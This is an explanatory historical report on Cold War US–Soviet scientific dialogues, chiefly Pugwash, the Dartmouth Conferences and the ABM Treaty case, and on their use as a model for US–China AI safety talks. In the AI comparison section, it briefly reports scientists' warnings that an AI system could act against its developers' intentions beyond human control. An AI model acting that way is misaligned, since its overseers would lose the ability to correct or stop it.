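# Cold War US–Soviet scientific dialogues as models for US–China AI talks

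## The Cold War scientists' talks and the comparison with AI

The Cold War scientific dialogues were unofficial meetings at which American and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons and how to limit them. The first took place in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, and others followed until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Participants and some historians say the meetings contributed to several arms control treaties. Since 2023, organisers of talks between Chinese and Western experts on artificial intelligence have used these meetings as a model.

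### The nuclear arms race

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, and in 1952 the Americans set off the first hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. In March 1954 an American test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific showered radioactive dust on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and the public came to fear fallout. Both stockpiles grew for decades. A chart accompanying *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, a memoir by von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), shows the American stockpile peaking in the mid-1960s and the Soviet one in the mid-1980s. Richard Garwin, an American physicist who discussed deep cuts with a Soviet colleague, puts the arsenals of that time at about 30,000 Soviet and 20,000 American warheads. Each government reasoned that a force able to survive a surprise attack would deter the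 other from trying one, so each had a motive to answer every new weapon the other built. This reasoning also made missile defences alarming, because a country with a working shield might strike first and survive the retaliation.

### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In Track I, officials negotiate for their governments and can commit their states. In Track 1.5, officials join outside experts but speak in a private capacity. In Track II, only non-officials take part, and they discuss matters of state without the power to settle them. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), people in the unofficial tracks can explore ideas that their governments cannot yet express, and can keep talking when official negotiations break down. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the phrase "Track Two" in 1981, 24 years after the Pugwash meetings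 began.

The labels fit the Cold War loosely, because the same meeting could be Track II for the Americans and close to Track 1.5 for the Soviets. Kraft and Sachse (2020) report in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* that Communist governments sent scientists they considered politically reliable, briefed them before a meeting and debriefed them afterwards. Western scientists came as individuals, and officials at home often distrusted them for going.

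### The main channels

The meetings began with a public statement, *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955). The philosopher Bertrand Russell read it in London on 9 July, a few months after the death of Albert Einstein, one of its eleven signatories. Russell, a firm anti-communist, had worked on the text with the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a communist, and both men had links to prominent Soviet scientists. No Soviet citizen signed, and the only signatory from the Eastern bloc was the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld.

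The signatories argued that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, that neither side could any longer win such a war, and that scientists should therefore meet to appraise the danger. They wanted governments to give up war altogether. They welcomed a ban on the bombs only as a first step, because they thought both sides would start making them again as soon as fighting broke out. Most of what the later talks achieved, or are said to have achieved, was similarly partial. States limited particular weapons and tests but went on preparing for war.

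Two years later 22 scientists, four of them Soviet, met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting, and the village gave its name to the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist based in Britain who had signed the Manifesto, became the first secretary general and held the post for many years. The founders wanted senior scientists from both blocs, and from countries in neither, to work on disarmament in private and then pass what they learned to governments through personal contacts. The conferences took place once or twice a year and were by invitation only. From 1961 working groups studied particular problems in more detail. By 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least one conference. A smaller offshoot, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, included only American and Soviet scientists.

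Pugwash's leaders said that scientific training gave people a common language and that scientists could set national loyalties aside during discussions. Kraft and Sachse call these claims myths, though indispensable ones. The leaders knew that the Cold War still influenced everyone in the room, but the idea of a community of scientists gave people from hostile states a respectable reason to meet.

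The Dartmouth Conferences, which began in 1960, did not depend on science. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *U.S.-Soviet Amity in Hanover* (1960) describes the first, held in private at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire from 28 October to 4 November. The ten Soviet delegates included a playwright, a composer, a film director and the general secretary of the country's Baptist union. Among the Americans were the former ambassador George Kennan, the choreographer Agnes de Mille and the engineer Jerome Wiesner. The five subjects included arms control, economic development in new nations and the citizen's role in foreign policy. Norman Cousins, editor of the *Saturday Review*, arranged the meeting, and the planners consulted the State Department. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *International Amity* (1975), the idea came from President Eisenhower. The talks were meant to keep prominent citizens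 of the two countries in conversation whatever their governments were doing. The Kettering Foundation, which later ran the series, said they had helped to keep communication open through the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Vietnam War.

In 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences set up its Committee on International Security and Arms Control, or CISAC, to meet the Soviet Academy of Sciences. CISAC was narrower and more expert than Pugwash. Its early members included Garwin, Wolfgang Panofsky and other senior physicists who had advised the US government on nuclear weapons. Pugwash was still active and the Dartmouth Conferences met again in 1984, so the National Academies overstate CISAC's role when they now describe it as having provided communication when no other channel existed. The Soviet leadership did take the new committee seriously. A party document in Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet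 Academies of Science* (2016) records a decision of the Central Committee's Secretariat, on 16 December 1980, about receiving a CISAC delegation in Moscow. Five secretaries voted in favour, and the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, was among those due to get an extract.

The last of the main channels grew out of a dispute over missile defence. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a space-based shield against Soviet missiles. Soviet scientists sent an open letter asking their American colleagues whether they still opposed such defences. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), an advocacy group that dates from the 1940s, replied in April that it did. The following month, at a conference in Moscow, the Soviet Academy formed a new committee to reach American scientists beyond the small circle of CISAC. *The Committee of Soviet Scientists Against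 the Nuclear Threat*, written at the time by Frank von Hippel, then chairman of the FAS, describes it as a high-level committee. Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and a vice-president of the Academy, organised it. The two groups began to visit each other and work out proposals together, and through Velikhov they could reach Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985.

### The treaties and who claims them

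Various writers credit these talks, Pugwash above all, with some part in eight agreements:

- The Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.
- The Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) barred states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and committed the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament.
- The Seabed Treaty (1971) kept nuclear weapons off the ocean floor beyond coastal waters.
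- The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons.
- The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) set strict limits on American and Soviet interceptors meant to destroy incoming missiles.
- The SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) froze the number of launchers for long-range ballistic missiles on each side.
- The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) eliminated all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.
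- The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) banned chemical weapons and required their owners to destroy them.

The first six appear in a draft memorandum of 24 September 1972 to the governing body of the Soviet Academy on the results of fifteen years of Pugwash. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista (2023) quotes it in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* from the papers of the Soviet physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov. Its wording is more cautious than the list suggests. Millionshchikov wrote that governments had taken up several proposals first discussed at Pugwash and had used them in working out treaties. He considered the meetings valuable because the people who attended knew the problems well and could unofficially inform the government bodies that dealt with them.

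The Norwegian Nobel Committee (1995) gave the best-known recognition, dividing that year's Peace Prize equally between Rotblat and the Pugwash Conferences for their efforts to reduce the role of nuclear arms in international politics and eventually to eliminate those arms. In its announcement, the committee praised Pugwash for bringing scientists and decision-makers together on constructive proposals, but named no treaty. Later writers have nonetheless linked the prize to treaties. Nathan Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, lists the test ban, the ABM Treaty and others as milestones that Pugwash influenced, and presents the prize as a reward for them.

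All this is weak evidence that the talks changed anything. Millionshchikov had attended Pugwash conferences himself and was reporting to the institution that took part in them, so he had little reason to be modest about the results. Most of the later lists come from Pugwash's own branches, and they do not match his. *What is Pugwash?*, published by the movement's student wing, ISYP, leaves out the Seabed Treaty and SALT I and adds the Chemical Weapons Convention. Pugwash also had a financial reason to claim success. Holden Karnofsky's *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (2019) describes it as in almost constant danger of insolvency, and an organisation in that position needs achievements to show donors. Von Hippel and his co-authors, writing as participants, likewise say that they and many others helped bring about the large cuts in warheads after the Cold War. They may well be right,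 but they are assessing their own work.

British Pugwash (2025) makes a loose claim that a 1962 meeting of American and Soviet scientists influenced the test ban treaty of the following year. It recalls that the scientists developed the idea of a "black box", a sealed set of instruments that would record earth tremors and so reveal secret nuclear explosions. The device itself did not make the treaty possible. Tremors matter mainly for detecting underground tests, which the treaty left legal, partly because the two governments could not agree on how to check a ban. The discussion may have helped in some other way, for instance by showing each side that the other was serious.

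Testimony from outside the movement is stronger evidence. Karnofsky finds the case for Pugwash fairly strong, in part because people closely involved in negotiating the test ban and the ABM Treaty credited the conferences directly. But even an apparent outsider may have taken part. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, count Henry Kissinger among the senior politicians who acknowledged Pugwash's work, and Kissinger had attended its meetings. Documents that might settle the matter are scarce, because many remain classified and the organisers preferred to discuss sensitive business in person or by telephone.

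It is harder to tell what would have happened without the talks. Governments had other reasons to sign agreements, and Evangelista points to the rough equality of the two arsenals, the cost of the arms race, the memory of the Second World War (strongest on the Soviet side) and popular protest, which mattered more in America. An idea discussed at a Pugwash meeting might have ended up in a treaty anyway. In the discussion of *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, its author doubts that the conferences were necessary even for the ABM Treaty, one of the agreements most often credited to them. James Voorhees, the historian of the Dartmouth Conferences, separates direct influence on policy from influence on the climate of opinion in which governments make it. Kraft and colleagues think that Pugwash arguably had indirect influence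 and may have had direct influence too. The general record supports little more than that, and a firmer conclusion would require tracing a single idea from a meeting to a decision.

### Why people compare AI with this

As in the Cold War, two rival powers, now the United States and China, are developing a technology that some of its inventors consider a danger to everyone. Leading researchers in the two countries know each other's work and often each other. Official talks between rivals are slow and guarded, so a private meeting of experts looks like an easier way to find out what both sides could accept. Gardels makes the comparison explicitly, presenting the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which have brought Chinese and Western AI scientists together since October 2023, as a similar exchange for a new danger. He co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted one of those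 meetings, so the AI talks, like the Cold War talks, are already being described by people sympathetic to them.

There are three places where the comparison could fail.

One difference is the relationship between the two countries. Evangelista, who asks what the Soviet experience might teach about nuclear contacts with China, notes that the Soviet economy was always smaller than the American one and in relative decline from the 1970s, which gave Moscow a reason to want the arms race to end. China's economy has been gaining on America's. Private contact between Americans and Soviets was also rare, so a scientist returning from a Pugwash meeting brought home something that few others could. Americans and Chinese have had far more contact, which makes meetings easier to arrange but perhaps less valuable. Evangelista leaves open whether Chinese scientists have the access to leaders that some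 of their Soviet predecessors had.

AI also differs from nuclear weapons in being developed commercially. Governments owned the nuclear weapons, so a physicist who persuaded the Kremlin or the White House had persuaded the owner. Most frontier models, which are among the most capable AI systems at a given time, are built by companies to sell. Gardels argues that billions from technology companies, together with worries about national security, have put the most ambitious and least cautious developers in the lead. Scientists who reached an understanding would have to persuade those companies as well as the two governments.

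The Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955 could point to Hiroshima and to the fishermen exposed to fallout from the Bikini test. It said that the best authorities all thought a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and that the people who knew most were the gloomiest. The scientists of IDAIS warn that humans could lose control of an AI system that acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. Other AI researchers think this unlikely or remote, and no disaster on the scale of Hiroshima has settled the disagreement. A government that doubts the danger, or fears falling behind more than it fears the technology, has less reason to listen to its scientists when they return from the talks.

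## Persuading Soviet scientists to oppose missile defence

Of the ideas discussed at the scientists' meetings, the easiest to trace towards a government decision is that defending cities against missiles makes both sides less safe. In January 1964 the Soviet Union was already building an ABM system around Moscow, and its scientists defended the work. Over the following years, American scientists pressed their Soviet colleagues to oppose ABMs. In May 1972 Soviet leaders signed a treaty that left each country only a small defence. The fullest account is Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, which draws on Russian archives and interviews with activists and policymakers. He concludes that networks like the scientists' sometimes played a crucial role in Soviet policy because they supplied information and ideas to a closed society.

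### The case against missile defence

The Americans began by arguing that any defence would let some weapons through. Jack Ruina, who ran the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency in the early 1960s, explained why in American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jack Ruina, 1986* (1986). In the Battle of Britain, the defenders shot down roughly one German bomber in ten on each raid. That was enough, because one load of ordinary bombs did limited damage and a bomber lasted only a dozen or so raids. But one hydrogen bomb can destroy a city, so stopping 99 bombers out of 100 would not save it. Missiles were even harder to stop. Nike Zeus, the American interceptor system of the time, could hit a single incoming warhead, but an attacker could send hundreds of decoys with it, each weighing only a pound or two. Ruina explained these weaknesses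 at the White House in November 1961 to President Kennedy, who showed little desire to deploy Nike Zeus.

The physicist Murray Gell-Mann gave two reasons why even a leaky missile defence could do harm. It would reduce arms-race stability, because the other side's military planners would fear that it might blunt their retaliation and would build more missiles. It would also reduce crisis stability, because its owner would be more tempted to strike first. The defence could never stop the enemy's full force, but it might stop the missiles that survived a first strike.

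A hypothetical example shows why adding warheads can be cheaper than stopping them. Suppose one country aims 100 warheads at its rival, and the rival buys 100 interceptors, each with an even chance of destroying the warhead it meets. About 50 warheads get through. If the attacker adds 50 warheads, the interceptors still destroy about 50, so about 100 get through. If an interceptor with its share of the radars costs $10 million, and a warhead with its share of a missile costs the same, the attacker has spent $500 million to offset a $1 billion defence.

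More generally, *n* interceptors that each succeed with probability *p* destroy *pn* warheads on average. If an interceptor costs *I* and a warhead costs *W*, the defender pays *nI* and the attacker pays *pnW* to replace the lost warheads, so the attacker spends less whenever *pW* is smaller than *I*. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of success, the defender spends less only when an interceptor costs less than half as much as a warhead. Decoys give the attacker a further advantage. If the attacker adds 900 decoys that the radars cannot tell from the 100 real warheads, only about ten of 100 interceptors will be aimed at real warheads, and they will destroy about five.

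The same shield works far better for a country that strikes first. Suppose its surprise attack destroys 80 of its rival's 100 warheads on the ground. It can then fire five interceptors at each of the remaining 20. If each interceptor has an even chance of hitting, a warhead has one chance in 32 of surviving all five, so on average fewer than one gets through. Real interceptors would do worse, because a decoy or jammer that fooled the first would probably fool the other four. But in a crisis, a government would still have to consider that its enemy might believe the calculation.

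American specialists had worked out the argument against missile defence before they presented it to the Soviets. Gell-Mann recalled a report on the subject so highly classified that very few people read it. The Effective Altruism Forum case study, which tests Evangelista's account claim by claim, finds no evidence that the talks produced a new policy idea here. Organisers who model AI talks on this case should therefore expect a meeting to spread an existing argument.

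### India, January 1964

The Americans put the case against missile defence to the Soviets at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. Gell-Mann, Ruina and Carl Kaysen, who had just left the White House as deputy national security adviser, had written a paper on the dangers of putting ABMs around cities. As a courtesy, they showed it to the Soviet delegation first. Gell-Mann recalls in *Meeting Millionshchikov* that the Soviets replied over breakfast the next morning. Millionshchikov, who led the delegation, said that Niels Bohr believed a correct theory in physics had to be crazy, and that the paper met this test. He said people stopped him in the streets of Moscow to ask what Soviet science could do about American missiles, and he promised them protection. The Americans tried not to laugh when he said that a Soviet government that gave up defending these people would not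 get a single vote at the next election.

Gell-Mann recorded this in 1997, 33 years later, so retelling may have altered the dialogue. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, a confidential American record of a December 1967 meeting in Moscow, supports the substance. At that meeting, Millionshchikov himself recalled that the Soviet side had opposed Ruina's 1964 proposal and had not even thought it worth analysing. He said they could not have put a ban on defences alone to their own public, or accepted it themselves, while they remembered the destruction of the Second World War so vividly. The initial Soviet objection is the best-supported link in the chain.

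The proposal reached Moscow through official channels as well as through Pugwash. The former Soviet negotiator Yuri Nazarkin (2021) quotes the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, on a lunch with William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, on 16 January 1964. Foster said that both countries could give up building a major ABM system, which he thought would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. Nazarkin traces the later negotiations to official consultations that began that year. The scientists had the advantage of being able to argue for days and return to the subject at later meetings.

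### Doty's study group and the change of mind

The scientists returned to the subject in the Soviet-American Disarmament Study, a bilateral offshoot of Pugwash. Its official name was the Committee on International Studies of Arms Control, according to *RG XXI-B*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' guide to the group's papers. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, became chairman in 1963, the Ford Foundation provided money, and Millionshchikov secured the cooperation of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The two sides first met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 7 to 20 June 1964. They talked off the record about international tension, the spread of nuclear weapons and anti-missile systems. They met again in Moscow in 1965.

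A few months after the breakfast in India, Millionshchikov joined Gell-Mann at his cafeteria table during a physics conference in Dubna, north of Moscow. In the version Gell-Mann gave to Web of Stories, an archive of recorded memories, Millionshchikov reminded him of the ABM paper, said "Well, it's not so crazy", and left for Moscow. Millionshchikov was not taking part in the conference, so Gell-Mann concluded that he had come only to deliver the message. According to the Forum case study, Evangelista relies on two American scientists who met Millionshchikov before and after his view changed and credited the informal meetings in between.

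Other recollections agree that Soviet scientists were persuaded but differ about when. Von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics* dates the decisive conversations to 1964 and says that Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of Soviet fusion research, then helped persuade their government. The Soviet scientists' open letter of 1983 placed the persuasion in the late 1960s, according to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*. The letter's writers, members of a younger group, had their own reason to recall the episode, since they wanted the Americans to stand by the old argument.

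### What the premier and the scientists said in 1967

Millionshchikov may have changed his mind in 1964, but Premier Alexei Kosygin, the head of the Soviet government, still supported missile defence in June 1967. When he met President Johnson that month at Glassboro, New Jersey, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, urged limits on ABMs. Kosygin defended them as a legitimate way to protect people and wanted to talk about offensive weapons instead. American officials kept records of the summit, so the evidence for it is stronger than for most of this history. Memory is less reliable, and Gell-Mann, in *Talks about banning anti-ballistic missile systems*, misdates the meeting to 1965.

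Six months later Doty's group met in Moscow for three days, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences record of the meeting is the best surviving evidence of what the Soviet scientists thought. It is hard to reconcile with the claim that they turned against missile defence in 1964. Alexander Shchukin, a radio engineer, argued at length that defence was perfectly moral at every level of armament. He disputed the American claim that Soviet ABMs had caused the United States to put several warheads on each missile. George Rathjens, an American weapons analyst, answered that this was happening, though perhaps the Americans were overreacting. Anatoly Blagonravov, an aerospace engineer, partly accepted the arms-race argument. He thought that designers would go on improving offensive missiles whatever the other side did, but conceded that defences could affect the number of missiles built.

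Millionshchikov was more open to limits than Shchukin. The agenda he proposed included ways of reducing ABM systems and keeping them "thin", meaning too small to stop a full attack. But he still insisted on dealing with offensive and defensive weapons together, and he thought, with some justification, that the Americans were the ones who had changed their position. In India they had proposed a ban on defences, but in a paper for the Moscow meeting Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, acknowledged that the Soviets preferred to limit both kinds of weapon together and agreed to discuss the problem in that form. "Not so crazy" was therefore probably an accurate report of Millionshchikov's view. He no longer dismissed the argument, but he had not accepted the American remedy. The agreements of 1972 followed the Soviet formula by pairing limits on ABMs with a freeze on offensive launchers.

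The Americans could also point to their record at home. Wiesner told the Soviets that he and Ruina had advised their own government against ABMs, and that when it decided to deploy some, he had attacked the decision in *Look* magazine. This made it harder to suspect that the argument was a trick to keep the Soviet Union undefended. But the Vietnam War still limited trust. It took up the whole second day, and Millionshchikov said he could not imagine an arms agreement while the Americans were fighting there. Evangelista treats such quarrels as a general obstacle to this kind of cooperation.

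### From the meeting room to the treaty

Some of the people in the room could certainly have relayed the discussion to others in government. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* identifies Shchukin as deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission, the body that oversaw Soviet weapons programmes. Silent observers at the back included Anatoly Gryzlov, a General Staff officer responsible for arms control, and a KGB colonel working at the Academy. The list also names Sergei Sokolov, a first deputy defence minister, but the meeting record appears to give only the surname, so that identification is less certain.

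The American government also used the occasion, and its officials briefed Doty's team in Washington on 5 December. National Security Archive's *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967) shows that almost everyone in the study group thought the most useful result would be to get the Soviets into the official talks Washington had already proposed. The Americans pressed for these talks in Moscow, but Millionshchikov replied that it was too early to take the scientists' questions to the government. He said that if he recommended them to a leader, the leader would examine him like a student, and he did not want to be caught without answers. He could therefore picture himself advising a leader on ABMs, but at the end of 1967 he was still not ready to do so on this proposal.

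About six months later, at the end of June 1968, the Soviet foreign minister, Gromyko, said that his government was ready to discuss limits on both offensive and defensive missiles. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August delayed the start of talks until November 1969. Doty's group met again in Moscow that October, in Cambridge in 1970 and in Moscow in July 1972. By the July meeting, Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had signed the ABM Treaty. It allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, and in 1974 they cut this to one. The treaty permitted little more than what Shchukin had called a cobweb in 1967, when he complained that a defence thin enough to leave the balance alone would be useless against an attack.

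The evidence that scientists influenced Soviet leaders in the years when they were making up their minds is mostly circumstantial. Evangelista shows that the scientists had personal and institutional ties to Brezhnev, Kosygin and the commission that handled arms control. He also reports that a Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed openly about ABMs at a Pugwash conference in 1967, and that the leaders learned of it. Soviet statements, both public and private, later used the American reasoning about stability. But the Forum case study finds very little evidence that any scientist appealed directly to a leader, and points out that Soviet officials may have borrowed American language just to start negotiations. Spencer (1994), in *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, notes that Evangelista had found less in the Soviet archives than one might hope. Researchers can follow the American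 side of the negotiations much more closely because Washington has released many of its papers, a selection of which Burr (2001) published in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*.

Even the participants gave conflicting accounts of Pugwash's influence. Millionshchikov's memorandum of September 1972 listed the ABM Treaty among the results of Pugwash. At the Moscow meeting in 1967, his colleague, the geochemist Alexander Vinogradov, had complained that governments had not carried out a single Pugwash proposal.

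### Other reasons for the Soviet decision

The most serious rival explanation is that the technology was poor. In May 1966 Spurgeon Keeny, a White House official, wrote that a very small number of missiles with decoys could probably overwhelm the Moscow system. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) quotes his memo and adds that the Soviet designers had planned for only six or seven incoming missiles. Leaders who knew this could give up a nationwide defence without losing anything. The American scientists may still have had some influence, since half of their argument was that defences would not work. But Soviet engineers could discover that for themselves, and Soviet readers could find the argument in an article that the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin published in *Scientific American* in March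 1968.

Cost also gave the leaders a reason to negotiate. Zubok writes in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* that awareness of the dangers and expense of the build-up led Brezhnev to hold arms control talks with three American presidents. This explains his interest in an agreement better than it explains his interest in limiting ABMs in particular. The Soviet Union could have saved money by cutting offensive missiles, but it kept building them. Still, the ABM system was an obvious thing to trade because it was expensive and did not work.

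The fight over ABMs in the US Senate is harder to interpret. In June 1968 the Senate refused to hold up money for Sentinel, the thin system that Johnson had decided to build, and Gromyko announced within days that Moscow was ready to talk. The timing suggests that the prospect of American interceptors moved the Soviet leaders more than any argument against them, but it cannot show what they were thinking, and they had been considering the American invitation for more than a year. In August 1969 the Senate spared Sentinel's successor, Safeguard, only when Vice-President Spiro Agnew broke a tie. Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary who campaigned for Safeguard, liked it partly as a bargaining chip. The vote was so close that the Nixon administration had reason to trade the system while it still could.

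The Forum case study rates two explanations for the Soviet leaders' acceptance of limits on ABM systems as equally likely. One is that their advisers had all lost faith in the technology, so the leaders would have accepted limits whatever the scientists said about stability. The other, which Evangelista favours, is that enough optimism about the technology survived that only the stability argument can explain the decision. The study rates the evidence that Soviet scientists changed their minds as strong, but the evidence that they needed the talks to do so, and that they then influenced their government, as weak. Yet it calls the case a big win for Track II diplomacy and proof that such talks can have very large effects. A commenter on the Forum objected that these conclusions do not follow from even odds, and asked for explicit probabilities.

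The objection is right that an even chance of having swayed a superpower's decision would be an excellent return for a donor funding a few conferences, but it is not proof that the conferences swayed anything. The odds that they produced the treaty are lower still. As the study's author told a different commenter, even if the Soviets had not proposed strict limits, the United States might have done so during the bargaining and the Soviets might have accepted. The surviving evidence supports the narrower claim that American scientists made the case against ABMs familiar, and then respectable, among Soviet scientists whom the leaders trusted, at a time when those leaders had other reasons to agree.

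The treaty's effect is also disputed. According to the case study, it probably did not slow the arms race much, because the Soviet stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972 and neither country had been about to build a large defence. National Institute Press's *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (2021) challenges the underlying theory that each side builds mainly in response to the other. If that criticism is correct, the scientists were passing on a partly mistaken idea. The treaty may have mattered more as a foundation for later agreements, since both governments had at least professed the same view of missile defence.

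### The American withdrawal

The United States used its one permitted site to protect a missile field in North Dakota and closed it in 1976. Reagan's 1983 plan for a shield in space reopened the argument, but the treaty outlasted both his presidency and the Soviet Union. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty lapsed in June 2002. By withdrawing, the American government rejected the American scientists' argument against missile defence, 38 years after the breakfast in India. A paper published in March 2002 by Pugwash (2002) attributes the decision partly to American domestic politics. During the 1990s a small group of Republicans in Congress, including Senate majority leader Trent Lott and Foreign Relations Committee chairman Jesse Helms, used their control of the agenda to push for missile defences and an end to the treaty. Russia,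 China and many American allies wanted to keep it.

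## Getting ideas to national leaders

In the ABM case, the weakest step was the last one, getting the argument from the Soviet scientists who had heard it to leaders who could act on it. Every unofficial dialogue faces this problem. Participants may agree on something sensible, but their agreement changes policy only if one of them can get a hearing from people in power, chooses to raise the subject there, and is talking to someone able to carry out the advice. In 1967 Millionshchikov could probably have got a hearing, but he held back. Some of his American counterparts could talk to a president, but the president then had to deal with the Senate.

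### Norman Cousins and the test ban

The founders of the Dartmouth Conferences planned from the start for access to national leaders. According to Graham (1973), *Dartmouth Gives Its Name to U.S.—Soviet Understanding*, Eisenhower wanted respected private citizens "near the levers of power" to talk off the record. The two governments could then review their proposals and later arrange official meetings without losing face. Cousins took the invitation to Moscow, and the Soviet leadership accepted on his fifth or sixth try. George Sherry, a later participant, said in an interview that the idea was Cousins's and that Eisenhower gave it his blessing (Russian Peace and Democracy, *George Sherry (Dartmouth Group), 1992*, 1992). In both accounts the president approved, whereas Americans who went to Pugwash could not count on presidential approval.

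At least one of the Americans at the first conference soon had power himself. Walt Rostow attended in the autumn of 1960, and by the following January he was working in Kennedy's White House. The organizers had chosen their guest well, but he got the job because of the election. Well-known participants also gave the meeting some protection. An editorial reprinted in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine addressed readers who might suspect that the Soviets were hoodwinking another group of Americans by listing who had gone, including Rostow, Kennan and the former senator William Benton.

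The third conference met at Andover, Massachusetts, from 21 to 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. According to Graham, Cousins recalled that the discussions there led directly to his becoming an unofficial go-between for Khrushchev, Pope John XXIII and Kennedy. Cousins met Khrushchev in Moscow that December. Early in 1963 the Soviet Union released Josyf Slipyj, the head of the Ukrainian Greek Catholic Church, after 18 years of imprisonment and exile.

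In April 1963 Cousins visited Khrushchev again, this time with a message from Kennedy about the test ban. The negotiators were stuck on how many times a year each country could inspect suspicious tremors on the other's territory. Khrushchev believed the Americans had signalled that three inspections would be enough. He had talked his colleagues into accepting three and felt humiliated when Washington asked for eight and then seven. Kennedy wanted him to know that this was an honest misunderstanding. Cousins came back convinced that Khrushchev could not ask his colleagues to accept another number, and he urged Kennedy to make a fresh start with a speech. On 10 June, at American University in Washington, Kennedy announced that high-level talks would open in Moscow and that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere. The negotiators finished the treaty on 25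 July, avoiding the dispute over inspections by leaving out underground tests.

Cousins certainly had unusual access, as a private citizen who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev in the year after the Cuban missile crisis. His influence is less certain, because much of the story comes from him. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, was also pressing Kennedy for a new approach that spring, and in April Kennedy and Macmillan wrote to Khrushchev offering to send senior envoys. Graham's account of Cousins's claims, published ten years later, credits the mission with the bishop's release, a Soviet pledge of greater religious freedom and some movement towards arms talks, but does not mention the test ban. Cousins seems to have helped convince two leaders who already wanted a treaty that the other side wanted one too. The Dartmouth Conferences deserve some credit, though less,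 for putting him in a position to be asked to carry the messages.

### An afternoon with Kosygin

The early conferences were not meant to influence policy, but by the fifth, in 1969, the organisers wanted them to. Each meeting came to include sessions with officials of the host country, and the Americans sometimes received government briefings beforehand. In 1981 Alexander Haig, Reagan's secretary of state, suggested points for them to stress. On the Soviet side, senior officials had received reports of the meetings since 1960. Several regular participants came from research institutes that advised the leadership, including Georgy Arbatov, who ran the Institute for US and Canadian Studies, and Yevgeny Primakov, a Middle East specialist who later became prime minister of Russia.

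The best-documented case of a conference's ideas reaching a leader came in July 1971. The sixth conference, in Kyiv, had discussed trade in detail, and both delegations favoured more of it. Ninety minutes after the last session, Soviet hosts asked four of the Americans to fly to Moscow at once. Premier Kosygin talked with them for about four hours that afternoon and asked them to tell Nixon that he agreed with the recommendations on trade. Graham calls the four men trade specialists, but they included James Gavin, a retired general, and Charles Yost, a former ambassador to the United Nations, as well as the banker David Rockefeller, so Kosygin was probably as interested in their connections as in their knowledge of trade.

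Graham overstates the conference's role in saying that the trade proposals Nixon and Brezhnev made at their May 1972 summit originated in Kyiv. Nixon had eased the rules on grain exports to the Soviet Union in June 1971, a month before the conference, and both governments were already looking for agreements to sign. But the meeting with Kosygin did give Washington an early and authoritative sign that Moscow was interested. Cousins made a similar claim about the seventh conference, held at Dartmouth in December 1972. The Americans there complained privately about the heavy fee that the Soviet Union charged Jews who wanted to emigrate, and several dozen students held a candlelight vigil. When Moscow relaxed the fee soon afterwards, Cousins telephoned the college's president to say he was convinced that this was a response. But in October Senator Henry Jackson had proposed withholding trade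 benefits from countries that restricted emigration, and most of the Senate had joined him, which gave the Soviet leaders a much stronger reason to relax the fee than the students did.

Graham plainly admired the conferences but still wrote that their results "may never be measured". Secrecy allowed participants to talk frankly, but it also limited what anyone could later prove. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Off the Record* reports that almost no journalists covered the fourteenth conference, held at the college in May 1984.

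### The Dartmouth task forces

In the early 1980s, as official relations worsened, the conferences began to do much of their work through small task forces, which met more often than the full conference and had a more stable membership. Doty, who had run the disarmament study group in the 1960s, and Arbatov led the arms control task force, which met 15 times between 1983 and 1992. In 1986 Arbatov went to the Reykjavik summit with the Soviet delegation, and afterward he gave the task force copies of the proposals his government had made there. This suggests that he trusted the Americans a good deal, although their government already had the proposals.

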